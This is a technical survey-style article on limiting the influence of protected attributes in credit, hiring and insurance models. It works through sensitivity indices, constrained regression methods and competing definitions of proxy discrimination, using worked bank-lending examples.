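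People who disagree about fairness in lending would mostly disagree about these two scores, yet both have a Shapley effect of 0.18 for gender and 0.82 for part-time work. A limit on the Shapley effect either allows both scores or forbids both, so a regulator who wants blindness and one who wants equal averages would have to write the same rule. The first-order and total indices do differ between the scores, as does the interaction index of gender and part-time work, which is −0.36 for the blind score and +0.36 for the gap-removing one. With only two inputs, the first-order index is the Shapley effect minus half the interaction index, and the total index is the Shapley effect plus half of it.

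When inputs are correlated, an attribute can have a first-order index of zero and still directly influence the score, although Bénesse and colleagues write that an index of zero rules this out. The gap-removing score is a counterexample, because it gives gender a large direct weight, chosen to cancel the gap that comes through working hours.

One could switch to the proportional marginal effects that Herin and colleagues introduced in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022). For the bank's linear scores, the proportional effect of gender is a²/(a² + b²), which is 0 for the blind score and 0.26 for the gap-removing score. A limit on this effect can distinguish the two scores, but only by allowing the blind score and rejecting the gap-removing one, however strong the proxy.

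Mean parity guarantees little about the rest of the distribution, as the last column of the table shows. Removing the gap in means lowers the Cramér–von Mises index only from 0.36 to 0.28. If the bank lends to everyone who scores above zero, it approves the same 400 men and 100 women under the gap-removing score as under the blind score. The score X − A/3 has the same index as the gap-removing score because both rank the applicants in the same order, and the index depends only on the ranking.

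The score AX satisfies full demographic parity, since 80% of each gender score +1 and 20% score −1. It does so by giving +1 to men who don't work part-time and women who do. Few people would call this fair because, once someone's working pattern is known, all the remaining variation in the score is due to gender, as the total index of 1 shows.

A Shapley effect of zero doesn't guarantee demographic parity either. In the earlier example, two groups both average 50 but differ in spread. If the score is a permitted input and the model outputs it unchanged, both groups have the same average output and the model doesn't use group membership. The Shapley effect of group membership is therefore zero, but the groups' outputs have very different distributions.

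Banks usually know more than two facts about an applicant, and adding inputs can lower the Shapley effect of gender. Suppose the bank adds savings, coded as a variable Z with variance 1 that is independent of gender and working hours, and uses the score X + 3Z. The variance of the score rises from 1 to 10, so the first-order index of gender drops from 0.36 to 0.036 and its Shapley effect from 0.18 to 0.018. The score now passes a 5% limit on either index, although the gap between men and women is still 1.2 points. All of these indices are shares of the score's variance, so they also fall when other variation grows.

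A regulator who cares about the gap itself can limit val({gender}) without dividing by the variance, as Petrulionyte and colleagues do. This suits a price in dollars, where the size of the gap is meaningful, better than a credit score, where the units are arbitrary. Dividing every credit score by ten would reduce val by a factor of 100 without changing any applicant's rank.

### Comparing the importance of two attributes

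Ruess also proposes constraints that compare attributes with each other. In one example, the ratio of the Shapley effect of gender to that of ethnicity must lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε for some small ε. With ε = 0.1, the ratio must be between about 0.90 and 1.11, so gender and ethnicity must be nearly equally important.

The ratio constraint controls the balance between the two attributes but does not limit how much they matter. Suppose gender and ethnicity are independent, each takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, and the score is their sum. Each has a Shapley effect of 50%, so the ratio is 1 and the model passes for every ε, even though the score contains no other information about the applicant. A model in which gender has a Shapley effect of 0.1% and ethnicity 0.2% fails, because the ratio is 0.5. If both effects are zero, the ratio is undefined.

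Limiting the difference between the effects of gender and ethnicity avoids the last two problems, but it still allows a model to depend heavily and equally on both, so it doesn't protect anyone by itself. It can be a useful addition to an upper limit, for instance when a company wants to be sure that it has not reduced the influence of gender while neglecting ethnicity.

Ruess presents these comparisons as the basis of existing notions such as disparate impact, a legal term for rules that are neutral on their face but disadvantage one group more than others. The best-known numerical test for disparate impact is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The rule compares groups within one attribute, such as men and women, rather than one attribute with another. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate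 as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The rule therefore sets a lower bound of 0.8 on the ratio of selection rates, but Ruess states it as an upper bound. Under that version, taken literally, an employer who hired men and women at the same rate would fail, and one who hired no women would pass.

An importance limit cannot reproduce the four-fifths rule, except when the index is zero and the ratio is 1. Suppose an employer has 500 male and 500 female applicants and hires 35 of the men and 15 of the women. The ratio of selection rates is 3/7, or 0.43, far below four-fifths. But the first-order index of gender is only 0.8%, because hiring is rare and nearly all the variation is between people of the same gender. If another employer hires all 500 men and 400 of the women, the ratio is 0.8, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the first-order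 index is 11%. A 5% limit on the index would therefore pass the first employer and fail the second. The blind credit score, used with a cutoff at zero, fails both tests, with a ratio of 0.25 and an index of 36%.

The guidelines may be rescinded. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review reports that the rescission is projected to take effect in January 2027 and would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines.

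### Limits on sets of attributes

Separate limits on gender and ethnicity can miss what happens to people at the intersection, as they do when the score is the product of the two attributes. In a more realistic case, similar to the lawsuit that Crenshaw analysed, an employer has equal numbers of applicants who are white men, white women, Black men and Black women. It hires 40% of each of the first three groups and no Black women, which means it hires 40% of men and 20% of women, and 40% of white and 20% of Black applicants. The variance of the hiring decision is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and gender and ethnicity each explain 0.01 of that, or 4.8%. The employer would therefore meet a 5% limit on each attribute, even though the two together explain 0.03, or 14.3%.

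Ruess suggests the Shapley-Owen interaction index for such sets. The Boolean model can again serve as an example (the output is X2 if X1 is true and X3 if not), this time with X2 and X3 as the protected attributes. Each set of inputs explains the following variance.

| Set | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| val | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

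The interaction index of X2 and X3 is the average of two terms, one without X1 and one with it:

½ [(1/8 − 1/16 − 1/16 + 0) + (1/4 − 1/8 − 1/8 + 0)] = 0.

Ruess concludes from this that X2 and X3 as a pair have no effect on the outcome and that one may call the model "completely unbiased" with respect to them. But the decision clearly depends on the two attributes, since val({2,3}) is 1/8, half of the total variance. People for whom X2 and X3 are both true always get a positive decision, people for whom both are false never do, and the rest have a one in two chance.

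The interaction index is zero because the separate contributions of X2 and X3 add up to what the pair explains (1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8). The index measures only what a pair explains beyond that sum, so it does not show how much each input explains alone. When the inputs are correlated, the index can also be zero because two opposite tendencies cancel, as in the credit score X − A/3. Gender alone explains 10% of the score's variation and part-time work alone explains 90%, so the index is 1 − 0.1 − 0.9 = 0, although the two inputs are correlated and both have weights in the formula.

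A limit on the interaction index does have a use, which is to detect a penalty that falls on Black women in addition to whatever falls on women and on Black people. To limit the influence of the pair as a whole, one has to limit the variance that the set explains:

val({gender, ethnicity}) / Var(f) ≤ ε.

This is the first-order index of the set. Both Ruess's specification language and the definition of intersectional fairness by Bénesse and colleagues allow it. Setting ε = 0 requires the same average output for every combination of gender and ethnicity. The Boolean model's value of 0.5 exceeds any sensible limit, and the employer who hires no Black women fails a limit of 5%.

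A limit on a set of attributes also applies to each of its subsets, because adding an attribute never decreases val. A model that keeps gender and ethnicity together below 5% therefore keeps each of them below 5%. Five protected attributes form 31 non-empty sets, and a single limit on the largest covers them all, although the groups it compares can become very small. A limit on a subset does not carry over to the whole set, whether it uses the total index or the first-order index. For example, a score that equals the applicant's ethnicity has a total index of zero for gender, but the set {gender, ethnicity} explains all of its variance. Bénesse and colleagues state that a model that avoids disparate treatment with respect to one attribute is automatically fair with respect to every set containing that attribute. With independent inputs, this is correct for interactions, because an attribute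 that the model ignores can't interact with anything, but it is wrong for the set as a whole.

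## How is a model built to stay within the limit?

The bank in the example can find a compliant score by trying different weights on gender until the index falls below the limit. A bank whose model has dozens of inputs has to fit it to past data while meeting the limit. Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues worked out a way to do this for linear regression in 2018. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (Scutari, Panero and Proissl, 2021) explains that method and proposes a simpler one.

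### Regression with a bound on explained variance

Suppose the bank has records of past borrowers and wants to predict an outcome y, such as how much of a loan a borrower repays. Let S be the protected attributes and X the permitted inputs, all measured as deviations from their averages. Komiyama and colleagues build the model in three steps.

1. Regress each permitted input on S by ordinary least squares and keep the residuals, U. These are what remains of the inputs after subtracting the best linear prediction from S.
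2. Write the prediction as Sα + Uβ, where α and β are lists of weights.
3. Choose the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible while Var(Sα) / Var(Sα + Uβ) ≤ r.

Least squares makes S and U uncorrelated, so the variance of the prediction is Var(Sα) plus Var(Uβ). The ratio in step 3 is therefore a share between 0 and 1. For a single attribute with two values, such as gender in the example, this share is the first-order index.

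In the bank example, regressing X on A gives a slope of 0.6, so U = X − 0.6A, which has a variance of 0.64. U averages zero among men and among women, so with β = 1 the average score αA + U differs by 2α between the two groups. Suppose the outcome, on a suitable scale, averages +1 for people who don't work part-time and −1 for people who do, regardless of gender. Without a limit, least squares then gives α = 0.6 and β = 1. This is the blind score, since 0.6A + (X − 0.6A) = X, and gender explains 36% of its variance. To meet a limit r below 36% while keeping β = 1, the bank has to shrink α until α² / (α² + 0.64) = r.

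| Limit r | α | Score | Average gap | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | X − 0.60A | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | X − 0.52A | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | X − 0.42A | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | X − 0.33A | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | X − 0.20A | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 or more | 0.60 | X | 1.20 | 0 |

The added error is the increase in average squared error over the model without a limit, whose predictions have a variance of 1. A limit of zero produces the gap-removing score and adds an error of 0.36, equal to gender's share in the unlimited model. Raising the limit to 5% halves the added error but brings back a gap of 0.37. The gap grows roughly with the square root of the limit, so even a small limit of 1% leaves 13% of the original gap.

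### What a limit of zero guarantees

When r = 0, the construction by Scutari and colleagues guarantees that the prediction has no linear correlation with the protected attributes. This is weaker than the independence they claim. For an attribute with two values, it amounts to mean parity, which doesn't guarantee equal approval rates. With a cutoff at 1, for example, the gap-removing score approves the 100 women who don't work part-time and no men.

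With several attributes, even the averages can differ between groups. Suppose one permitted input equals the product of the codes for gender and ethnicity, as the score did in an earlier example. The two attributes determine this input exactly, but it is uncorrelated with each of them, so step 1 leaves it unchanged and a model with r = 0 can use it freely. The bank can prevent this by including in S a separate column for each combination of groups. A similar problem arises if the relation between age and an input is curved, because step 1 removes only the straight-line part.

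The residuals may even reveal the attribute. In the bank example, U is the same as the gap-removing score, which has a different value for each combination of gender and working pattern, so anyone who knows an applicant's U can work out their gender. A linear formula cannot use this information, but a more flexible model can.

*FairSHAP* (Bian, 2025) reports results that fit this explanation. Correlation Remover, one of the methods it compares, removes the inputs' linear relation with the protected attribute, much as in step 1, and passes the adjusted inputs to another model, here gradient-boosted trees. On the Adult income data, the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions was 0.182 with the adjustment and 0.181 without it. On a standard set of 1,000 German loans, the gap was 0.084 with the adjustment and 0.051 without it, though both figures varied a lot between test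 runs.

### Models that need the attribute for each applicant

The bank needs each new applicant's gender to use the regression model, even when r = 0 and gender has no weight of its own, because it must subtract 0.6A from X to calculate U. A lender that does not know applicants' gender, or is not allowed to use it, cannot apply this model.

In 2019, Zafar and colleagues proposed an alternative model that uses only the permitted inputs and limits the covariance between the prediction and each protected attribute. Scutari (2023) recommends it in an article on the *fairml* software package for cases where collecting the attribute from new people is a problem. Fitting the model still requires the attribute.

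This alternative can make the model much less useful. In the bank example, a model without gender has the form bX, and its covariance with gender is 0.6b. The bank can meet any limit on the covariance by making b smaller, but this changes neither the order of the applicants nor gender's 36% share of the variance. At a limit of zero, everyone gets the same score, as they would in any model the bank builds without gender that satisfies mean parity. When Scutari and colleagues set the limit to zero on real data, the model also dropped all its inputs. They explain that the constraint removes useful information along with information about the protected attribute. A model with several inputs doesn't have to give everyone the same score, because weights of opposite sign can cancel the inputs' covariances with gender. For instance, if two proxies have the same variance and are equally correlated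 with gender, their difference is uncorrelated with it.

### From constrained optimisation to a ridge penalty

Step 3 is a difficult optimisation problem because the average of two permitted models can exceed the limit. Under a 5% limit, for example, the bank may use α = 0.18 with β = 1 or β = −1, but not with their average, β = 0, because gender would then be the only input. Komiyama and colleagues convert the problem into a convex one that standard software can solve. Under certain assumptions, the solution is also optimal for the original problem.

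Scutari and colleagues avoid the difficulty by leaving β at its ordinary least-squares value and shrinking only α with a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights in α to the squared error. The larger λ is, the smaller α becomes and the less of the prediction S explains, so a simple search over λ finds the value at which the share equals r. If the model without a penalty already meets the limit, λ is zero. With the bank's 1,000 applicants and a 5% limit, λ is about 2,270.

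The paper also gives a closed formula for λ when the protected attributes are independent of each other. The printed formula contains the squared length of the vector Sᵀy, but the derivation gives the unsquared length, and only that version gives the right answer for the bank.

For a 5% limit, the exact solution to step 3 is α = 0.20 and β = 1.11, and the ridge solution is α = 0.18 and β = 1. The ratio of α to β is the same in both, so the two scores rank applicants identically. The exact solution adds slightly less squared error, 0.165 instead of 0.173. Scutari and colleagues object that the change in β is hard to interpret, because U is already uncorrelated with S. Raising β helps meet the limit by making the rest of the prediction vary more, which lowers the share due to S.

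Because the ridge solution also satisfies the limit, the exact solution can never have a larger error on the data used to fit it. Yet the ridge model had the smaller error on three of five data sets for every limit above zero, and on a fourth for limits above 5%. Scutari and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind the conversion to a convex problem do not hold for those data sets. In all four, some of the protected columns were almost redundant, which makes the calculation unstable. The ridge model's advantage is therefore its numerical robustness.

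They also found that Komiyama and colleagues had mistakenly used a penalised regression in step 1 of the original experiments, which leaves the residuals correlated with S. If the bank added a penalty of 200 in step 1, for example, the slope would be 0.5 instead of 0.6. With r = 0, the score would then be X − 0.5A, which has a gap of 0.2. In a simulation with three protected attributes and three permitted inputs, ignoring this correlation changed the calculated share by 3% to 5% of its value for limits of 1% and 2%, and by up to 16% for a limit of 10%.

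The five data sets were:

- crime rates in 810 US communities
- reoffending by 5,855 offenders in Florida (the COMPAS data)
- the incomes of 4,908 people in a US survey of young people
- the grades of US law students
- the German loans.

Scutari and colleagues tried limits between 0 and 50%, fitting each model on nine-tenths of the data and testing it on the rest. With r = 0, their ridge model is identical to the model of Komiyama and colleagues. For higher limits, the ridge model predicted better, although the difference was negligible for the crime and loan data. Wherever the limit changed the fitted model, the predictions on the test data also met the limit.

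For yes-or-no outcomes, they replace variance with deviance, the usual measure of error in logistic regression, and limit the share of the model's improvement in deviance that comes from S. This differs from limiting the first-order index of the predicted probabilities or of the decisions. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines how many of the positive cases a model finds with how many of its positive predictions are right. Across all the limits, F1 was between 0.614 and 0.649 on the Adult data, with sex and age as protected attributes, and between 0.689 and 0.703 on the COMPAS data. Even the strictest limit lowered F1 by at most 0.035. A well-known method that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018 scored 0.679 on the COMPAS data and 0.581 on the Adult data, even though it had to deal only with sex on the latter.

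The same approach works with other criteria. For a version of equalised odds, one regresses the prediction on the true outcome and S together and limits the share of the explained variance due to S.

The fairml package provides all these models in the programming language R, and its "unfairness" setting controls the limit. For most practical applications, Scutari recommends a low positive limit rather than zero because it balances fairness and accuracy better. Mittal, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) have since included the models in *dsld*, a package for teaching statistics.

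### When nobody has recorded the attribute

Fitting any of these models requires knowing which group each person belongs to. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) extends the approach to data without this information and to data with more inputs than people.

Lin and Booth start by estimating the protected attribute with a mixture model, which describes the population as a blend of hidden groups, each with its own typical values of certain inputs. An algorithm alternates between estimating each person's probability of belonging to each group and updating the groups' typical values, until the estimates settle. They then regress all the inputs on these probabilities and keep the residuals, as in step 1 above.

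For numerical outcomes, the method limits the share of the prediction's variance that the estimated groups explain. For yes-or-no outcomes, it fits a logistic regression with a penalty on the covariance between the predicted probabilities and the estimated groups. If there are very many inputs, a procedure called SEMMS first selects a few of them.

The bank in the example could not use this method. To describe two hidden groups, it would have to estimate three numbers: the size of one group and the rate of part-time work in each. Without the gender column, its data provide only one relevant number, the overall rate of part-time work. With two groups and only yes-or-no inputs, the method needs at least three inputs, and Lin and Booth stress that even three may not be enough.

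The hidden groups also may not match the protected attribute, because the model divides the data in whatever way best describes the inputs. For the Adult data, Lin and Booth estimated sex from age, marital status and relationship status, with an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC was 0.62 for race in the COMPAS data and 0.57 for sex in a data set of 452 heart patients. They consider these estimates accurate enough for the later steps.

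The method for choosing which inputs to use in the mixture model may make the problem worse. For numerical outcomes, it keeps the grouping that leads to the most accurate final predictions. For yes-or-no outcomes, it can choose the grouping with the smallest difference in outcomes between the estimated groups. Neither rule tests whether the groups are real. A meaningless grouping would do well on both rules because it has almost no relation to the outcome.

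The table compares an ordinary model, a model constrained with the true attribute, and Lin and Booth's model with the estimated attribute. The figures are averages over five random splits of the data.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Equalised odds gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | Ordinary | 0.856 | 0.046 | 0.089 |
| Adult (sex) | True attribute | 0.845 | 0.040 | 0.058 |
| Adult (sex) | Estimated attribute | 0.837 | 0.025 | 0.058 |
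| COMPAS (race) | Ordinary | 0.681 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| COMPAS (race) | True attribute | 0.674 | 0.154 | 0.122 |
| COMPAS (race) | Estimated attribute | 0.678 | 0.130 | 0.132 |

The new model reduced accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the Adult data and 0.3 on the COMPAS data. The reported gap on the Adult data fell from 0.089 to 0.058, an improvement of 35%, although Lin and Booth describe it as near zero and improved by about 50%. For their own model, they also replace the usual parity gap with a measure based on the estimated groups, so the figure of 0.058 does not show how differently the model treats actual men and women. They acknowledge that errors in estimating the groups may limit the protection for people in the real groups.

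All three real data sets have yes-or-no outcomes, so Lin and Booth tested the limit on explained variance only in simulations. One simulation had 100 people and 104 inputs, four of which affected the outcome. One of the irrelevant inputs was strongly related to the hidden attribute. SEMMS selected that input in about half the runs, which made the predictions worse.

In another simulation, fairness reduced accuracy more when the most useful input carried information about the hidden attribute. In that case, the error rate ranged from about 10% to 30% as the penalty increased, whereas it stayed between about 18% and 25% when the input carried no such information.

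### Penalising attributions in a neural network

No single weight in a neural network corresponds to the influence of gender, so an early solution was to penalise an attribution score during training. In *Logic Constraints to Feature Importances*, Picchiotti and Gori (2021) calculate how much each input contributes to each prediction by tracing the output backwards through the network. They divide these contributions by the largest one, so the most important input always scores 1. Training then minimises the sum of the prediction error and a penalty, which applies when the protected attribute scores above a chosen cap and grows with the excess.

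They first tried this on the German loans, with five inputs and a cap of zero on gender. Gender, which had been the third most important input, became irrelevant to the predictions, and other inputs, such as the applicant's job, became more important.

They then applied a cap of zero to race in the Adult data. With a strong enough penalty, changing a person's recorded race no longer affected the prediction, but white and non-white people still had different rates of positive predictions. In practice, the cap makes the model blind to recorded race, much as a total index of zero would, although Picchiotti and Gori present it as a way to express demographic parity.

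To reduce the influence of proxies, the method adds weaker penalties on the other inputs, in proportion to each input's correlation with the protected attribute. This helps with a few strong proxies but not with many weak ones. In the earlier example of a thousand features that together identify a person's group 94% of the time, each feature has a correlation of only about 0.05 with the group, so it would receive about 5% of the full penalty. The penalties also apply to everything an input contributes, including information unrelated to the protected attribute.

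With these additional penalties, the average difference in error rates between the racial groups (a measure of equalised odds) shrank from 0.104 to 0.063. The AUC of the predictions hardly changed, at 0.810 compared with 0.809 for the original network. Leaving race out of the data gave a difference of 0.080 and an AUC of 0.781. It is unclear why leaving out race lowered the AUC so much when penalising race and its proxies did not. The networks had only four hidden neurons, so chance in training may explain part of the difference. Another simple method, which removes some training examples to balance the data, came closest to equalised odds, with a difference of 0.036 and an AUC of 0.797.

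### Editing the training data

Bian's FairSHAP method uses attributions to change the data instead of the model. It starts from discriminative risk, the change in a person's prediction when one switches only their protected attribute. For the bank's linear scores this is 2|a|, which is zero for the blind score and 1.2 for the gap-removing score. The main aim is therefore to reduce direct dependence on the attribute.

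FairSHAP first trains an ordinary model and matches each person with the most similar person in the other group who had the same outcome. It then uses Shapley's formula to divide the discriminative risk among the person's features. If a feature contributes at least 0.05 to that risk, FairSHAP replaces its value with the matched person's value. It then trains a new model on the edited data. New applicants' records don't need editing, but the new model still takes the protected attribute as an input.

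Bian tested the method with gradient-boosted trees. The table shows results before and after the edits.

| Data | Accuracy | Discriminative risk | Parity gap | Training data changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans (sex) | 0.665 → 0.663 | 0.079 → 0.024 | 0.051 → 0.030 | 1.6% |
| COMPAS (sex) | 0.670 → 0.661 | 0.088 → 0.063 | 0.155 → 0.133 | 1.1% |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.669 → 0.663 | 0.100 → 0.084 | 0.144 → 0.134 | 1.3% |
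| Adult (sex) | 0.872 → 0.869 | 0.032 → 0.027 | 0.181 → 0.156 | 0.1% |
| Adult (race) | 0.872 → 0.872 | 0.040 → 0.028 | 0.103 → 0.085 | 0.1% |

On two further data sets, discriminative risk fell by about 5%. The edits were few and reduced accuracy only slightly, but most of the parity gap remained in nearly every case. For the German loans and the COMPAS data, the reduction in the gap was smaller than the typical variation between the five test runs. Deleting the protected attribute was not a reliable alternative. When Bian removed race from the COMPAS data, the gap rose from 0.144 to 0.207.

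Bian proves that the edits reduce discriminative risk by the sum of the Shapley values of the replaced features, apart from a remainder due to interactions. The proof applies to the original model on the edited records, not to the new model trained on them. Bian also shows that the remainder is small if matched people are very similar. This second result requires a smooth model, so it does not cover boosted trees, whose predictions change in steps.

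Another theorem bounds the parity gap by the discriminative risk plus the distance between the two groups' distributions of other features. For the bank, that distance is 0.6, the difference between the 80% of men and 20% of women who don't work part-time. A lender that approves exactly those applicants who don't work part-time has zero discriminative risk and a parity gap of 0.6, so reducing the risk to zero may not narrow the gap at all.

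### Reweighting the probabilities behind a price

An insurance price depends on a formula and a probability distribution of losses. *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (Miao and Pesenti, 2026) changes the distribution. The insurer first models losses using all the information it has, including protected attributes. To price a customer, it then considers the losses of everyone with the same permitted characteristics, so the customer does not have to state their gender when asking for a quote.

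The price must have zero sensitivity to each protected attribute. Sensitivity is the rate at which the price changes when one multiplies the attribute by a number slightly different from 1 and holds everything else fixed. In one example, the loss is β₁x + β₂xd plus random error, where d is the protected attribute, and the price is the expected loss. The sensitivity is then β₂x times the average of d among customers with characteristics x.

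If that average is not zero, the insurer can make it zero by giving some customers more weight and others less. Miao and Pesenti choose the reweighting that does this with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution. They also require the expected loss for each x to stay the same, so that no group of customers subsidises another. If a solution exists, it is unique, and it weights each possible case by an exponential function of its loss and its contribution to the sensitivity.

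Even with one protected attribute, a solution may not exist. If gender is coded as +1 and −1, equal weights for men and women make the average zero. If the codes are 1 and 2, no weights can do this because every value is positive, and age has the same problem. Miao and Pesenti note that the codes for categories are often arbitrary, so whether the method works can depend on an arbitrary choice. The indices based on explained variance avoid this problem because they do not change when one relabels the categories.

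When several attributes are protected, the same weights must satisfy a separate condition for each. Suppose all customers with certain characteristics are either men from an ethnic minority or women from the majority. Gender is coded as +1 for men and −1 for women, ethnicity as 2 for the minority and −1 for the majority, and each contributes to losses in proportion to its code. The sensitivity to gender is then zero only if the men have half the total weight, and the sensitivity to ethnicity is zero only if they have a third, so the insurer can meet either condition but not both.

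For such cases, Miao and Pesenti find a separate set of weights for each attribute and then combine them into a barycentre, the distribution that is closest to all of them on average. They impose the condition on expected losses only in this second step. The result is a compromise, so it may still be sensitive to every attribute. In the example, the men would get between a third and half of the total weight without the condition on expected losses.

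If an insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the condition on expected losses prevents the reweighting from changing any price. Unless the insurer drops the condition, the reweighting can only change prices that also include something else, such as a margin for unusually large losses. The unchanged price can still depend on gender through the permitted characteristics. For instance, if 80% of customers who don't work part-time are men, the expected loss for these customers mostly reflects men's losses, and the women among them pay the same price. Miao and Pesenti leave this kind of indirect discrimination for future research.

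## What counts as a proxy, and how much of its influence belongs to the protected attribute?

The blind credit score depends on gender only through part-time work, so most people would call part-time work a proxy for gender. But researchers define the word in several incompatible ways. Tschantz (2022) compares them in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* and concludes that none is clearly the correct one. Before the bank can limit the influence of proxies, it has to decide which inputs are proxies and how much of their influence to attribute to gender.

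### Four definitions of a proxy

Under the broadest definition, a proxy is any input correlated with the protected attribute. Ceccon and colleagues use this definition and measure the combined strength of all the proxies in a data set. They train a model to predict the attribute from the permitted inputs and calculate the model's AUC. Part-time work predicts gender with an AUC of 0.8.

This definition excludes very little, because nearly everything about a person is at least weakly correlated with gender or ethnicity. The correlation also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines an input that is strongly correlated with a protected attribute in the United States and in Atlanta, but not in Georgia as a whole or worldwide. It is unclear whether this input is a proxy in a hiring tool that is sold worldwide but used mostly by employers in Atlanta. The definition also covers inputs that are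 not used as substitutes for a protected attribute. A doctor who uses a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele to predict sickle cell anaemia is not using it as a substitute for race, although the results are correlated with race.

Raskutti and colleagues define a proxy more narrowly, as an input that adds information about the attribute beyond what all the other inputs provide. Part-time work meets this definition if it is the bank's only input. If the bank also records weekly hours, part-time status follows from the hours and adds nothing, so it is no longer a proxy. If the bank has two identical columns for part-time work, neither is a proxy, even though the columns reveal as much about gender as before. Other inputs can also turn something into a proxy. In Tschantz's example, the language people speak at home is a much better guide to whether they are immigrants once one knows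 which country they live in.

The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, whose work Tschantz analyses, call an input a proxy if it helps to predict the outcome because it stands in for the protected attribute. For example, membership of a certain Facebook group might help an insurer predict claims, but only because members tend to have a genetic predisposition to cancer. An insurer that already knew who had the predisposition would learn nothing more about claims from the membership. Insurance researchers similarly define proxy discrimination as pricing that rests on implicitly inferring a protected attribute.

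One way to test for this is to fit the model with and without the protected attribute and compare the weight on the suspected proxy. The result for the bank depends on who repays:

- If repayment depends only on working pattern, part-time work has a weight of 1 in both models, so it is not a proxy.
- If repayment depends only on gender, the weight is 0.6 without gender and 0 with it, so part-time work is purely a proxy.
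- If repayment depends equally on both, the weight is 0.8 without gender and 0.5 with it, so 0.3 of the 0.8 comes from standing in for gender.

The test can fail when the proxy and the attribute predict the outcome equally well. Tschantz points out that ridge regression splits the weight equally between two identical predictors, so either one will look like a proxy for the other if the auditor suspects it.

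A fourth definition is causal. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It defines a proxy as a variable that the protected attribute affects, directly or through other variables, and that people choose to label as a proxy because they think it should not affect the decision. If women work part-time more often because they do more childcare, part-time work can be a proxy. But if part-time work is correlated with gender only because the bank's advertising attracts men with full-time jobs and women with part-time ones, it is not a proxy, even though the table of 1,000 applicants would look the same.

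Tschantz objects that this definition misses some obvious proxies. An employer that wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs could hire only people willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both this willingness and low healthcare costs, and neither causes the other.

| A proxy is an input that... | Is part-time work a proxy for gender? |
|---|---|
| is correlated with the attribute | Yes, the correlation is 0.6 |
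| adds information about the attribute | Yes, unless another input gives the same information |
| predicts the outcome by standing in for the attribute | Depends on who repays |
| lies on a causal path from the attribute | Depends on why the correlation exists |

An auditor can check the first two rows from the applicants' records. Checking the third also requires repayment data, and checking the fourth requires an assumption about the world.

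### Using a proxy

A model can have access to a proxy without using it. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) adopts Tschantz's distinction between proxy capacity, which is how well an input can stand in for the protected attribute, and proxy use, which is whether the input affects the model's output.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a proxy as a step in a model's calculation whose result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the output. The attribute and the result must each predict the other. Suppose a bank serves two mostly white postcodes and two mostly Black ones. It uses a proxy for race if it lends only in the two mostly white postcodes, but not if it lends in one of each, even though an applicant's likely race could still be inferred from the full postcode.

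Association can be measured on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (each determines the other). Part-time work and gender score only 0.16. Influence can be measured by replacing a person's value with a randomly drawn one and calculating how often the decision changes. For the blind score with a cutoff at zero, it changes half the time. The bank is therefore using a proxy if the threshold for association is 0.1, but not if it is 0.2.

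Looking inside the model can reveal hidden uses of a proxy. In one of their examples, a bank infers race from postcodes but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in them and will probably decline. The offers then have no association with race, even though the bank used race to decide who received them. Similarly, the score AX satisfied demographic parity while using gender.

Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition of proxy use can meet four reasonable conditions if it looks only at what a model computes and not at how the model is written:

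- A model that responds to the attribute itself uses it.
- Replacing an input with a formula that always gives the same value doesn't change whether the model uses the attribute.
- Adding an input that the model ignores doesn't change this either.
- A model whose inputs are independent of the attribute doesn't use it.

A small example shows the conflict. Suppose Z is +1 for applicants with savings and −1 for those without, and is independent of gender. The bank also has a column M = AZ. The score MA responds to gender, so it uses gender. But A always equals MZ, so the bank can replace A with MZ and write the score as M × MZ, which equals Z. The second and third conditions then imply that a score of Z also uses gender, while the fourth implies that it doesn't.

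Their solution is to judge the program as written, so MA counts as using gender and Z doesn't. An auditor then needs the code, whereas the importance indices require only being able to run the model. Two banks could also receive different verdicts even if each applicant would get the same score from both.

### Credit for an attribute the model doesn't use

People who agree that part-time work is a proxy may still disagree about how much of its influence to attribute to gender. Gender's Shapley effect in the blind score is 0.18 if the auditor keeps the correlation between gender and part-time work, and zero if the auditor ignores it. Researchers call the first kind of attribution observational or conditional, and the second interventional, because the second shows what would happen if someone changed one input and left the others alone.

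Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version. They object that observational Shapley values give credit to inputs the formula never uses, which *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* calls "Shapley's joke". They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. Only the entered values cause the output. If a clerk changes only the gender entry on a loan application, the blind score stays the same, so gender deserves no credit. This argument does not require knowing how gender affects working hours.

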